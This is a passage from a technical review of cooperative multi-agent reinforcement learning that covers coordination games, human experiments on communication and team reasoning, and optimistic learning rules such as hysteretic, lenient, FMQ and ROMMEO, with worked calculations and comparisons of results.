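| II | 700 each | 900 | Red | 32 of 130 |
| III | 900 each | 700 | Blue | 18 of 25 |

Without messages, most players in every game settled on Blue. When both partners announced Red in Game II, which has the structure of Aumann's stag hunt, both then chose it only 25% of the time, compared with 93% in Game I, which supports Aumann's argument. In Game III, players mostly kept their agreements, but fewer than half of the announcements were for Red, and play settled on Blue even with messages. Clark and colleagues suspect that the gain from 900 to 1,000 seemed too small to justify the risk.

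*Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) reports a very different result with similar payoffs, from an experiment in Barcelona in which only one of the two players sent a message. Pairs reached the better equilibrium in 284 of 330 cases (86%), against 19% without messages. But when everybody knew that the sender had chosen an action before writing the message, announcements of the better action led to the better equilibrium only 46% of the time, and the results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. Farrell had predicted that the order might matter, because a speaker who has yet to choose may be talking itself into the better action, while one who has already chosen can only be trying to influence the listener. Schlag and Vida (2020), in *Believing When Credible*, also find in a theoretical model that credibility depends on the timing of messages.

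These games show that the motive to deceive matters a great deal in some settings, and that removing it is not always enough. None of them has a common payoff, so they don't test the claim that announcements become credible when payoffs are identical.

### How people play without messages

Colman and colleagues cite experiments on Hi-Lo itself in which more than 96% of players chose High. These results can't show how players reach that choice, because team reasoning and level-k theory both predict High.

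Bardsley and Ule therefore used a game with a common payoff in which the two theories predict different choices. Two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both win that amount, and if they differ, both lose the larger number. The optimum is for both to pick 10. Against a partner who picks at random, picking 10 loses 8 on average, while the best replies, 2 and 3, lose only 5.2. Of 44 people in Amsterdam, 64% picked 10 and only 7% picked 2 or 3. When the same people knew that a computer would choose their partner's number at random, 14% picked 10.

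As in the climbing game, the optimal action does worse than a safer one against a partner who plays randomly. But most people expected a human partner to play better than that, and 10 was in fact by far the best choice against the people who took part. Still, if they had been paired at random, both partners would have chosen 10 in only about 40% of pairs.

A second experiment with 90 people made the optimum harder to work out, for instance by having players solve a small arithmetic problem to find the most valuable number. About half still chose the optimum. Some picked lower numbers with a human partner than with a computer they knew would play its part in the optimum, which suggests they didn't fully trust other people to get it right.

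People do well less consistently when the best available plan looks unattractive. Suppose two players get 10 each for matching on either of two options they cannot tell apart, and 9 for matching on a third. If both pick one of the 10s at random, they match only half the time and average 5, so choosing the 9 is better. Similarly, in the penalty game, agents that cannot tell a and c apart and have no convention do best by playing b when k is below −6.

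Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) gave 126 students in Trento eighteen games, including the one with payoffs of 10, 10 and 9 (*Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*). Significantly fewer than a third of the students picked the 9. Across the eighteen games, many of which paid the two players unequal amounts, the share who chose the option that team reasoning recommends ranged from 1.6% to 96.8%. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) had used similar games, with four 10s and one 9, in two earlier experiments (*Explaining Focal Points*). Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, while people in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often. Faillo and colleagues conclude that people use both best-response reasoning and team reasoning, and that features of the game determine which prevails.

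Group size also matters. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studies a minimum-effort game in which each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Any effort level that all players share is an equilibrium. In groups of 14 to 16 people, 31% chose 7 in the first round, but by the tenth round 72% chose 1, and the minimum was 1 in every group. But small fixed groups tended to converge on the best outcome.

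Much of this difference comes from the number of teammates who must all choose 7. If the others can choose only 7 or 1, then 7 is worth choosing if the chance that all of them choose it is at least one half. In a pair, the partner must be at least 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of fifteen, each of the fourteen others must be at least 95% likely to do so.

The game is not strictly a common-payoff game, because players pay for their own effort, so a player who works harder than the rest earns less. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version in which effort cost nothing, so everyone in a group received the same amount. Choosing 7 could then never lower a player's earnings, and nearly everyone came to choose it. The climbing game also has a common payoff, but an agent that plays its part in the optimum can still lose 30.

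## Learning rules that judge an action by its best outcome

An agent that knows the climbing matrix can judge each action by the best reward it can lead to, and it then chooses a. An agent that has to learn the payoffs can do nearly the same by remembering the highest reward each action has brought so far. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this idea into a learning rule, distributed Q-learning. As in plain independent Q-learning, each agent keeps one value per action and does not observe its teammates. The difference is that the values can only rise:

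Q(a) ← the larger of Q(a) and r

In the climbing game, agent 1's values rise to 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, and agent 2's rise to 11, 7 and 6, so both agents choose a. A reward of −30 does not change these values, because the rule is based on the assumption that such a reward is due to a teammate that has not yet learned its part and will do better later. Agents that give high outcomes more weight than low ones on this assumption are called optimistic learners.

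In the penalty game, the values of a and c both rise to 10, so the agents also need a convention to break the tie. Each agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest value. In tasks with several steps, r includes the discounted value of the next state, as in plain Q-learning.

### Why the guarantee needs a deterministic game

Matignon and colleagues report a proof that distributed Q-learning finds an optimal joint policy in every common-payoff Markov game with deterministic rewards and transitions. In such a game, a joint action taken in a given state always gives the same reward and leads to the same next state. If an agent repeats an action in the same state and gets a different reward, its teammates must have acted differently. The team can therefore get the highest reward again by repeating the joint action that produced it in that state. Once the agents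 have tried every joint action, each agent's value for an action equals the best the team can achieve with it, and the highest of these values is the optimum.

Exploration cannot lower these values, because bad rounds leave them unchanged. The agents can therefore explore at a constant rate, without the carefully chosen schedule for reducing exploration that plain Q-learning depends on heavily.

The argument fails when the game's own payoffs are random. In the variant of the climbing game where (b, b) pays 14 or 0 at random, the first 14 sets the value of b to 14 for both agents, and it stays above the 11 for a. From then on they play (b, b) and average 7. In Matignon and colleagues' test, only 7% of trials ended at the optimum, and the agents in those trials must never have received the 14.

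Random transitions cause the same error. An action that leads to a very good state one time in a hundred gets the same value as an action that always leads there.

The starting values matter too, because the rule cannot correct a value that is too high. If every value in the climbing game started at 20, no reward would change any of them. Matignon and colleagues therefore start them at the lowest reward in the game.

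### Two learning rates

In hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, low rewards count, but less than high ones. The agent uses a learning rate λ when the reward is at least as high as its current estimate and a smaller rate μ when it is lower:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ (r − Q(a)) if r ≥ Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + μ (r − Q(a)) if r < Q(a)

With a learning rate of λ = 0.1 for raising estimates and μ = 0.01 for lowering them, a reward of −30 lowers an estimate of 4.6 to about 4.25. Plain Q-learning with a rate of 0.1 would lower it to 1.14. If μ equals λ, the rule is plain Q-learning, and if μ is 0, the estimates never fall.

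The estimates settle where the upward and downward corrections balance. Suppose the teammate in the climbing game plays uniformly at random and λ is ten times μ. Agent 1's values settle at about 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, and agent 2's at about 6.7, 3.3 and 5.4. Both agents rank a first, although its average reward is −6.33. Agent 1 ranks a first whenever λ/μ is more than 5, and agent 2 whenever it is more than 7.

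Random rewards make it hard to choose this ratio. If both agents play *b* in the variant with the 14, the learned value of *b* settles at 12.7 when the ratio is 10, which is more than the 11 that *a* can earn. Keeping it below 11 requires a ratio under about 3.7, but then neither agent would rank *a* first against a random teammate, so no fixed ratio meets both requirements. Agents can still succeed if they settle on *a* early, because they then lose 30 whenever one of them tries *b*. With a ratio of 10, 82% of Matignon and colleagues' trials reached the optimum.

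### Forgiveness that fades

Agents need optimism most at the start, when their teammates choose badly. Once their teammates have settled, they need accurate averages of their rewards. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) therefore let agents ignore most low rewards at first and fewer as learning goes on.

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give a revised version. Each action has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent takes that action. If the reward is at least as high as the current estimate, the agent makes the usual update. If it is lower, the agent makes the update only with probability

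1 − e^(−1/(θT))

and otherwise ignores the reward. The constant θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, a low reward counts 2% of the time at first, 22% of the time after the agent has taken the action 500 times, and 95% of the time after 1,000.

Panait and colleagues describe a run that shows why each action has its own temperature. They used a version of the climbing game in which every joint action gives one of two rewards at random. Both agents first came to value b at 14 and chose it often. This cooled b, so its low rewards began to reduce its value. The agents then tried other actions. Because a was still warm, high rewards raised its value while the penalties barely affected it, and both agents moved to a. With one temperature for all actions, the time spent on b would have cooled a as well, and the penalties would have kept its value down.

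The same idea helped in cooperative coevolution, the setting in which Wiegand first described relative overgeneralization. Panait and colleagues used a surface with a broad peak of height 950 and a narrow one of height 1,050, and scored each candidate by its best result with several partners. With one partner per candidate, the final solutions averaged 960. Using nine partners, the best fixed number, raised the average to 1,042. Starting with ten partners and soon dropping to two raised it to 1,047 with the same number of evaluations.

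### Counting how often the best reward comes

Kapetanakis and Kudenko's method, FMQ (for "frequency maximum Q-value"), instead relies on how often an action's best reward comes up. The agent can probably count on a reward that comes up nearly every time, while a rare one may have been luck. The agent learns ordinary average values, but when it chooses an action, it adds a bonus to each average. The bonus is the action's highest reward so far, times the frequency of that reward, times a constant.

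Matignon and colleagues' recursive FMQ replaces the bonus with a weighted average. For each action, the agent keeps the average reward Q, the highest reward M and an estimate F of how often M occurs, and it scores the action at

(1 − F) Q + F M

F jumps to 1 when the agent receives a new highest reward. It then rises slightly each time M recurs and falls slightly each time the reward is lower. The jump helps the agents coordinate. When they first play (a, a), both receive 11 in the same round, so both score a at 11 and can switch to it together.

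If both agents play b in the variant with the 14, Q is about 7 and F about one half, so b scores about 10.5. Action a, the right choice, scores 11 once both agents play it reliably, which is only about half a point more. Recursive FMQ works only in games with a single state. Matignon and colleagues later extended it to games with several states as SOoN ("Swing between Optimistic or Neutral").

### How the rules compare

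Matignon and colleagues compared several of these rules in the climbing game with fixed rewards, partly random rewards (where only the reward for (b, b) is random), and fully random rewards. Wei and Luke later ran a larger comparison, with 10,000 runs per entry instead of 500. Each entry gives the share of runs that ended at the optimum, with Matignon and colleagues' figure first and Wei and Luke's second. A dash marks an untested case.

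| Learning rule | Fixed rewards | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16% / 17% | – / 18% | – / 18% |
| Distributed | 100% / 100% | 7% / 28% | – / 39% |
| Hysteretic | 100% / 100% | 82% / 75% | 0% / 26% |
| FMQ | – / 100% | – / 99% | – / 39% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% / – | 100% / – | 58% / – |
| SOoN | – / 100% | – / 100% | – / 87% |
| Lenient | – / 100% | – / 99% | – / 90% |

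With fixed rewards, every form of optimism nearly always works. When rewards are random, the rules that adjust their optimism to the evidence or reduce it over time do best. The safe action, c, is more tempting in Matignon and colleagues' version of the fully random game than in Wei and Luke's, because its average reward for agent 1 against a random teammate is 3.67 rather than 1.67.

Both research teams tuned each rule separately, so the table compares the rules at their best. In Matignon and colleagues' climbing games, plain Q-learning ran for 1,000 rounds, distributed and hysteretic learners for 3,000, and recursive FMQ for 5,000. Hysteretic learners also needed a cooling schedule, while distributed Q-learning and recursive FMQ worked with constant exploration. For the lenient learner, Wei and Luke set θ to ten million when rewards were fixed, to 1,000 in the partly random game, and to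 10 in the fully random one. The right amount of lenience therefore depended heavily on how random the game was, and an agent in a new task does not know how random it is.

Optimism can also do harm where plain Q-learning has no trouble. Matignon and colleagues tested a small game of Boutilier's in which agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch worth 7 and a branch where the agents must match their actions. A match is worth 10 and a mismatch costs a penalty. In the random version, the safe branch pays 14 or 0 instead of 7. They ran 200 trials for each setting:

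| Setting | Plain Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100, fixed rewards | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| No penalty, random safe reward | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Penalty of 100, random safe reward | 12% | 0% | 39% |

With distributed Q-learning, agents succeed in the first setting, where they otherwise fail, but fail in the second, where they otherwise succeed. When both difficulties are present, even hysteretic learners usually miss the optimum.

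Ignoring penalties hurt distributed Q-learners in Matignon and colleagues' pursuit task. Two predators hunt a randomly moving prey on a grid, and their own moves go astray 20% of the time. The team earns 10 for a catch, which needs one predator to move in while the other stands next to the prey. It loses 50 if a predator attacks without support or the two collide. After training, distributed Q-learners made about 25 catches and incurred about 6.1 penalties per 1,000 steps, while hysteretic learners made about 40 catches and incurred 3.3 penalties. Plain Q-learners incurred only 2.3 penalties but caught the fewest prey. Overall, the distributed learners lost about 55 per 1,000 steps and the hysteretic learners gained about 230. These figures are averages over only five runs.

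Poor observation has much the same effect as randomness. In a task with four predators that could perceive one another's positions only roughly, distributed Q-learners never learned to coordinate. A predator can get different results in situations that look the same to it, and the rule keeps only the best result.

Whether optimism works also depends on how the teammates learn. Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with different kinds of learner in the climbing game with fixed rewards. Out of 10,000 runs, it reached the optimum 9,999 times with another lenient learner and 9,933 times with a distributed Q-learner, but only 27 times with a plain Q-learner and 7 times with a hysteretic one. They left the partners at their default settings, so better tuning might have helped, but leniency is of little use if the teammate still avoids action a.

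### Telling luck from a teammate's choice

An agent using any of these rules has to guess why a reward was low or high. A joint-action learner does not, and it can limit its optimism to which joint action the team will take. In the partly random climbing game, it learns that (b, b) is worth 7 on average, however often it receives a reward of 14.

In 1998, Claus and Boutilier proposed judging an action by its best outcome. In their optimistic Boltzmann exploration, an agent scores each action by the highest value of any joint action that includes it, then applies the Boltzmann rule to these scores. In the climbing game, agent 1's scores are 11, 7 and 5. Claus and Boutilier also proposed scoring actions by a weighted average of this best case and the ordinary expected value. If the teammate plays uniformly at random in this game, agent 1 ranks a first when the best case has a weight above 4/7,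 and agent 2 does so when the weight is above 2/3.

*Pareto Actor-Critic* applies the same principle to deep learning. An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) with the help of a learned value function (the critic). During training, the critic learns the values of joint actions, and each agent's policy update evaluates an action as if the teammates chose the best match for it. In the climbing game this pushes both agents towards action a, and random rewards do not distort the critic's estimates because it learns averages. But the number of combinations to search grows quickly with the size of the team. With seven agents and six actions each, an agent must compare 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations of its teammates' actions for each of its own actions.

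Zhu and colleagues' MaxMax Q-learning avoids this search and keeps the agents independent. Each agent learns a model of the next states that can follow its action, depending on what its teammates do. It samples several of these states and updates the action's value using the best one. The name refers to the two maximisations, one over possible next states and one over the agent's next action. But because the agent does not see its teammates' actions, it cannot tell whether a good next state came from good teamwork or from chance.

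### Clipped advantages

Methods that adjust policies directly usually use advantages. An action's advantage is how much better the result was than the agents expected in that state. MAPPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A reward of −30 therefore makes an agent less likely to choose action a, even if its teammate was at fault.

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sets negative advantages to zero. Good results still make an action more likely, but bad results no longer directly make it less likely, so it can lose probability only when other actions gain. A more general version multiplies negative advantages by a factor η between 0 and 1, where 0 is full optimism and 1 is ordinary MAPPO.

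Clipping does not immediately rank the optimal action first. When both agents in the climbing game choose uniformly at random, the team averages −3.4 a round. Agent 1's clipped advantages then average 6.0 for a, 6.6 for b and 5.1 for c, so a is close behind b, whereas without clipping it would be far behind c. As the team's expected reward rises, fewer rewards exceed it. If it were 5 and the teammate still chose uniformly at random, only rewards of 6, 7 and 11 would exceed it, and the clipped advantages would average 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c.

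In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the clipped version of MAPPO earned 275 over 25 rounds of the climbing game, or 11 a round, while MAPPO and HAPPO earned 175, or 7 a round. The clipped version also reached the optimum of the penalty game at every penalty they tried, down to −100. MAVEN and a method that adds noise to the advantages did no better than MAPPO in the climbing game or in the penalty game with a nonzero penalty. Both methods vary exploration but still count bad outcomes against an action, so more varied exploration alone did not solve the problem.

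Zhao and colleagues then tested clipping on larger tasks, including some in which different agents control different joints of a simulated robot. Clipping beat the strongest competing methods on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the other six. The agents learned more slowly at first on the robot tasks, because clipping discards the information in bad results.

Deep versions of hysteretic Q-learning performed worse. In Overcooked, the most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst scores. Q-learning updates the estimate for each state using the highest estimate in the next state, so an overestimate spreads to earlier states. Zhao and colleagues' method estimates the return of the current policies and applies optimism only when it updates those policies, so the optimism does not inflate its value estimates.

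Zhao and colleagues also prove that the optimal policy is a fixed point of their update, so training stays there once it arrives. Training may not reach it, though, because (b, b) is also a fixed point. When both agents always play b, every reward equals the expected 7 and all advantages are zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that misleading random rewards can still draw agents to an inferior result, and they leave tests of the partly optimistic version in games with such rewards to future work.

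Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, address alter-exploration, the noise that one agent's exploration adds to its partners' rewards. Their method restrains exploration without changing how low rewards are scored. Each step counts for the smaller of two quantities, which are how much the joint action improves on the team's current policy and how far the agent's exploration exceeds a target that rises during training. The method beat strong alternatives on three sets of cooperative tasks. It protects coordination that a team already has, which may be a disadvantage in the climbing game. If the team is at (*b*, *b*) and one agent alone tries *a*, the reward is 37 lower than under the current policy, so the rule would discourage the action that leads to the optimum.

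### Optimism as a taste for risk

Most of these rules began as practical fixes. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* derives optimism from an explicit objective. Suppose an agent's action can have several outcomes, depending on its teammates, and outcome x has probability p(x) and value Q(x). An ordinary learner takes the average. The optimistic learner may replace p with more favourable probabilities q, but it pays for the change:

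value = the maximum over q of Σ q(x) [ Q(x) − (1/β) log(q(x)/p(x)) ]

The average of log(q/p) under q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from p. A larger β makes optimism cheaper. At the maximum, the expression in square brackets must be the same for every outcome, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting more probability to an outcome where it is higher. Call this common amount V. Then q(x) = p(x) e^(β(Q(x) − V)), and because these probabilities must add up to 1,

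V = (1/β) log E[e^(βQ)]

where E is the average under the original probabilities p. In finance, this formula is the entropic risk measure, with the sign changed so that it favours risk instead of avoiding it. As β approaches 0, V becomes the ordinary average, and as β grows, V approaches the best outcome. In the climbing game, agent 1's values against a teammate who plays uniformly at random are:

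| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (average) | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | −0.29 | −0.05 | 1.81 |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Very large (best outcome) | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Action a becomes agent 1's best action when β reaches about 0.08, and agent 2's when β reaches about 0.125. Moderate risk-seeking is therefore enough to reverse the ranking that causes relative overgeneralization.

Risk-seeking does not remove the inferior equilibria, however. If the teammate is certain to play b, then a has only one possible outcome, −30, and no value of β can change it. A distributed Q-learner that has received the reward of 11 once would still value a at 11. The paper proves that, among deterministic policies, the stationary points of its gradient method are exactly the Nash equilibria. The risk-seeking learner's optimism disappears as its teammates become predictable, so it has to reach the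 right equilibrium before their policies settle.

The formula applies optimism only to the agents' choices and averages over the environment's randomness. Independent agents that learn from samples have difficulty keeping the two separate, and the paper's method for doing so assumes deterministic transitions. An agent that applied the formula directly to the rewards it received would make the familiar mistake in the partly random climbing game. When both agents played b, it would value b above 11 if β were more than about 0.215.

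The paper's gridworld test, in which risk-seeking agents favour the better of two meeting points, uses exactly calculated values. It therefore shows that the objective can lead to the optimum, but does not test learning from experience. For that, the paper uses a task in which two agents jointly tilt a table to keep a ball at its centre. Over ten random seeds, the final scores were:

| Method | Mean ± standard deviation |
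|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.04 | 169.2 ± 1.6 |
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.01 | 168.6 ± 2.0 |
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.003 | 168.1 ± 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 ± 2.0 |
| Plain Q-learning | 167.1 ± 4.1 |

The best risk-seeking setting beat hysteretic learning by 1.3 points, or 0.8%, which is less than either method's standard deviation. With ten seeds each, a gap this small could easily arise by chance. Plain Q-learning came within about 1% of the best score, so the task leaves little room for any form of optimism to show a benefit.

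## An objective for one agent that takes its teammates' optimality as given

Optimistic learning rules mostly work by discounting low rewards. Another way to make an agent optimistic is to have it assume that its teammates act optimally and use the rules of probability to infer what it should do. Tian and colleagues used this assumption to build an objective that each agent can maximise on its own. The objective, ROMMEO ("regularized opponent model with maximum entropy objective"), extends control as inference, a method for single agents.

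### Control as inference

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) shows how an agent can choose actions by inference, much as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. The agent treats "I acted optimally" as the evidence and infers the actions that would explain it.

To do this, Levine adds an optimality variable to every time step. This is a yes-or-no random variable O that equals 1 if the step is optimal, and its probability depends on the reward r:

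P(O = 1 | state, action) = e^r

This is a valid probability only if r is never positive. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward ensures this and doesn't change the resulting action probabilities. If all actions are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the probability of each action given O = 1 is proportional to e^r, which is the Boltzmann rule with a temperature of 1. Three actions with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

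Over several steps, the probability of a sequence of states and actions is proportional to the probability that the environment produces it, times e raised to its total reward. Levine shows that when the environment is deterministic, the resulting policy maximises the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. The size of the rewards therefore matters, not only their order. If the three rewards were 20, 10 and 0, the best action would get more than 99.99% of the probability.

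Plain inference goes wrong when chance plays a part. Suppose a gamble pays 20 with a probability of 1% and −10 otherwise, for an average of −9.7. The inference values it at

log(0.01 × e²⁰ + 0.99 × e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 15.4

and so prefers it to a certain reward of 15. If the agent takes success as given, it must also conclude that it was probably lucky. Levine describes this as assuming some control over the environment. He corrects it by letting the inference change the agent's policy but not the environment's true probabilities, so that the agent averages over chance events as usual.

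An optimality variable also does not represent what the agent does not yet know. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) stresses that reinforcement learning is the problem of learning to control an unknown system and argues that Levine's framing has a clear shortcoming. In the climbing game, an agent that has never received the 11 has no reason to infer that it should play a, so it still has to explore.

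### Optimality in a team

In a team, the reward no longer measures how well one agent chose. If agent 1 plays a and agent 2 plays b in the climbing game, the reward is −30. Under Levine's definition, agent 1 was then almost certainly not optimal, even though a is its action in the only optimum.

Tian and colleagues therefore redefine the variable. For agent 1, o₁ = 1 means only that its action comes from its optimal policy, its part of the team's optimum. They link this to the shared reward R only for the case in which the teammate is optimal too:

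P(o₁ = 1 | o₂ = 1, a₁, a₂) ∝ e^R(a₁, a₂)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Agent 1's objective is to maximise

log P(o₁ = 1 | o₂ = 1)

which is the log of the probability that it is optimal, given that its teammate is. They reason that if everyone plays optimally, the team gets its maximum reward, so this is the probability of the maximum as agent 1 sees it.

The link to the reward is an assumption that doesn't follow from the definition. By the definition, agent 1 is optimal in the climbing game if and only if it plays a. The formula with e^R instead gives every joint action some weight, including (b, b). The agent can therefore do the calculation before it knows which policy is optimal, but the result then depends on the scale of the rewards.

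### Deriving the lower bound

Consider a single round with two agents. The probability in the objective is a sum over all joint actions:

log P(o₁ = 1 | o₂ = 1) = log Σ P(a₂ | o₂ = 1) P(a₁ | a₂, o₂ = 1) P(o₁ = 1 | o₂ = 1, a₁, a₂)

The last factor is proportional to e^R by assumption. Tian and colleagues treat the middle factor as a constant, so agent 1 starts with no preference among its own actions. The first factor is a prior, a starting belief about what an optimal teammate does. Call it P(a₂). Apart from a constant, the objective is then

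log Σ P(a₂) e^R(a₁, a₂)

The agent now introduces two distributions that it can adjust. The teammate model ρ(a₂) gives the probability of each teammate action, and the conditional policy π(a₁ | a₂) gives the agent's reply to each of them. Multiplying and dividing every term by ρπ turns the sum into an average over joint actions drawn from ρ and π:

log E[ P(a₂) e^R / (ρ(a₂) π(a₁ | a₂)) ]

The log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. The objective is therefore at least

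E[R] + E[H(π)] − KL(ρ ‖ P)

Here E[R] is the expected reward, H(π) is the entropy of the agent's replies, and KL(ρ ‖ P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teammate model from the prior. The agent maximises this lower bound. In a single round, the best ρ and π make the two sides equal.

For longer tasks, the bound is the sum of these three terms over all steps. Tian and colleagues adopt Levine's correction and use the environment's true transition probabilities on both sides, so they cancel.

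### Bending the teammate model towards the optimum

An agent normally trains its model of a teammate on the teammate's past actions. In ROMMEO, the agent also optimises this model for expected reward, which rises when the model assigns more probability to teammate actions that lead to high rewards. This shifts the model towards what the teammate should do.

Without the divergence term, the agent could assume the most convenient teammate and respond to that one, while the real teammate, which has no access to the agent's policy, does something else. Tian and colleagues therefore set the prior to the observed frequencies of the teammate's past actions. The divergence term then penalizes the agent more the further its model of the teammate is from those frequencies.

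The best solution has a closed form. Let Q(a₁, a₂) be the learned value of a joint action, and let α be an adjustable weight on the entropy term. Then

π(a₁ | a₂) ∝ e^(Q(a₁, a₂)/α)

ρ(a₂) ∝ P(a₂) [ Σ e^(Q(a₁, a₂)/α) ]^α

where the sum runs over the agent's own actions a₁. The first line is the Boltzmann rule applied to a known teammate action. The second multiplies the observed frequency of each teammate action by a measure of how much the agent could earn in reply.

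In the climbing game with α = 1, agent 1 adds up e^R down each column. Column a gives e¹¹ + e⁻³⁰ + e⁰, or about 59,875. Column b gives about 1,098 and column c about 553. The table shows the models that result from two priors, first with the original rewards and then with all rewards divided by ten.

| Rewards | Prior on a, b, c | Teammate model on a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 33%, 33%, 33% | 97%, 2%, 1% |
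| As given | 1%, 99%, 0% | 36%, 64%, 0% |
| Divided by ten | 33%, 33%, 33% | 35%, 26%, 39% |
| Divided by ten | 1%, 99%, 0% | 1%, 99%, 0% |

With normal rewards, agent 1 becomes almost certain of a even if its teammate plays at random. If the teammate has played b in 99 out of 100 rounds, the model still assigns a 36% probability to it playing a. If the teammate never plays c, the model favours a over b once the observed frequency of a exceeds about 1.8%.

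The agent randomizes among its replies according to the teammate model. With the prior of 1% and 99%, agent 1 therefore plays action a about 36% of the time. If its teammate keeps playing as before, the team averages about −6.2 a round, whereas it would average about 6.6 if agent 1 always played b.

That sacrifice eventually raises the team's reward if the teammate reasons the same way. Suppose both agents know the payoffs, both have been playing a 1% of the time and b 99% of the time, and each prior always matches the teammate's current policy. After one update, agent 1 plays a 36% of the time and agent 2 plays it 29% of the time, and the team's average reward falls from 6.3 to −6.9. After the second update, both play a about 96% of the time. Alternating best replies can never make this move from (b, b) to (a, a). The move requires that a has sometimes been played, since a prior of exactly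 zero stays at zero.

### Optimism about teammates but not about chance

The same calculation can be read as a taste for risk. With α = 1, the probability that agent 1 plays a₁ is proportional to e^V(a₁), where

V(a₁) = log Σ P(a₂) e^R(a₁, a₂)

This is the entropic risk measure with β = 1, which *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses to evaluate an agent's actions. Against a teammate that plays a 1% and b 99% of the time, action a earns −29.6 on average, but V(a) is 6.4, close to V(b), which is 7.0. For other values of α, the step that chooses the teammate model has the same form, with each teammate action valued by the replies it allows.

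ROMMEO assumes that teammates act optimally, but not that chance events turn out well. In the variant of the climbing game where (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, plain inference would value that joint action at log(0.5 × e¹⁴ + 0.5 × e⁰), or about 13.3, and so rank it above the joint action with a reward of 11. A ROMMEO agent observes its teammate's actions, so like a joint-action learner it learns the average value of 7.

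### How the scale of the rewards sets the optimism

Dividing every reward in a game by ten changes neither its optimum nor its equilibria. Yet in the table above, it cuts the probability of a under a uniform prior from 97% to 35%, making c more likely than a under the model. The bending multiplies the odds of a against b by about 55 with the original rewards, but by only 1.3 with the smaller ones.

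Repeated updates do not make up for this. If each prior again follows the teammate's current policy, then with the smaller rewards both agents end up playing a only about 39% of the time, and the team averages about −2.9 a round in the original units. If all rewards were instead ten times larger than normal, a prior of only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ on a would be enough for the model to favour a over b, so the teammate's record would hardly matter.

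The divergence from the prior has a fixed weight of 1, so whether the rewards outweigh it depends on the units the engineer has chosen for them. Levine notes that in the single-agent case, a temperature has the same effect as rescaling the rewards. In ROMMEO, α can't fully replace rescaling because it changes only the entropy term. With the normal rewards and a uniform prior, raising α to 10 gives a teammate model with 27% on a, 2% on b and 71% on c. If the teammate plays c, agent 1 can reply with b for 6 or c for 5, so it can vary its replies without losing much reward. If the teammate plays a, only one reply earns a good reward. Changing α to control exploration therefore also changes what the agent expects of its teammate.

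### The algorithm

ROMMEO-Q, the version for small tables, repeats these steps for each agent:

1. Compute the teammate model and the conditional policy for the current state from the closed forms.
2. Mix the replies according to the teammate model and draw an action from the result.
3. Observe the teammate's action, the reward and the next state, and store them in a replay buffer.
4. Set the prior for each state to the frequencies of the teammate's actions in the buffer.
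5. Draw stored examples and move each Q towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

The value of a state in the last step is

V = log Σ P(a₂) [ Σ e^(Q(a₁, a₂)/α) ]^α

with the outer sum over the teammate's actions and the inner one over the agent's own. Optimism about teammates therefore also enters the estimates for earlier states.

A second version, ROMMEO-AC, handles continuous actions and uses neural networks for the values, the policy, the teammate model and the prior. The agent samples a teammate action from its model, then chooses its own action in response. Agents do not share values or policies during training, but each must be able to observe its teammates' actions.

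### Experiments on the two test games

Tian and colleagues tested ROMMEO-Q on repeated rounds of the climbing game over 100 episodes. (They print payoffs of 5 and 3 for (c, c), presumably by mistake, since they call the game fully cooperative.) They compared it with joint-action learners, FMQ, PR2 (a related method described below) and WoLF-PHC, an algorithm that learns faster when it is doing badly than when it is doing well. ROMMEO-Q was significantly more likely than any of them to end at (a, a). Its advantage in reward over FMQ looked small, which they attribute to the small difference between payoffs of 11 and 7. In Wei and Luke's much larger comparison, FMQ always reached the optimum of this game when rewards were fixed, so its weaker result here may come from shorter training or different settings.

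They also ran ROMMEO-Q with the observed frequencies in place of the teammate model, to isolate the effect of the bending. The closed forms show why the bending should matter. An agent that draws its teammate's action from the observed frequencies and then replies to it will play *a* about as often as its teammate, because *a* is nearly always its reply to *a* and almost never its reply to *b* or *c*. If the teammate plays *a* in a third of rounds, so does the agent, and neither has a reason to play it more often. With the bending and a uniform prior, agent 1 plays *a* 97% of the time.

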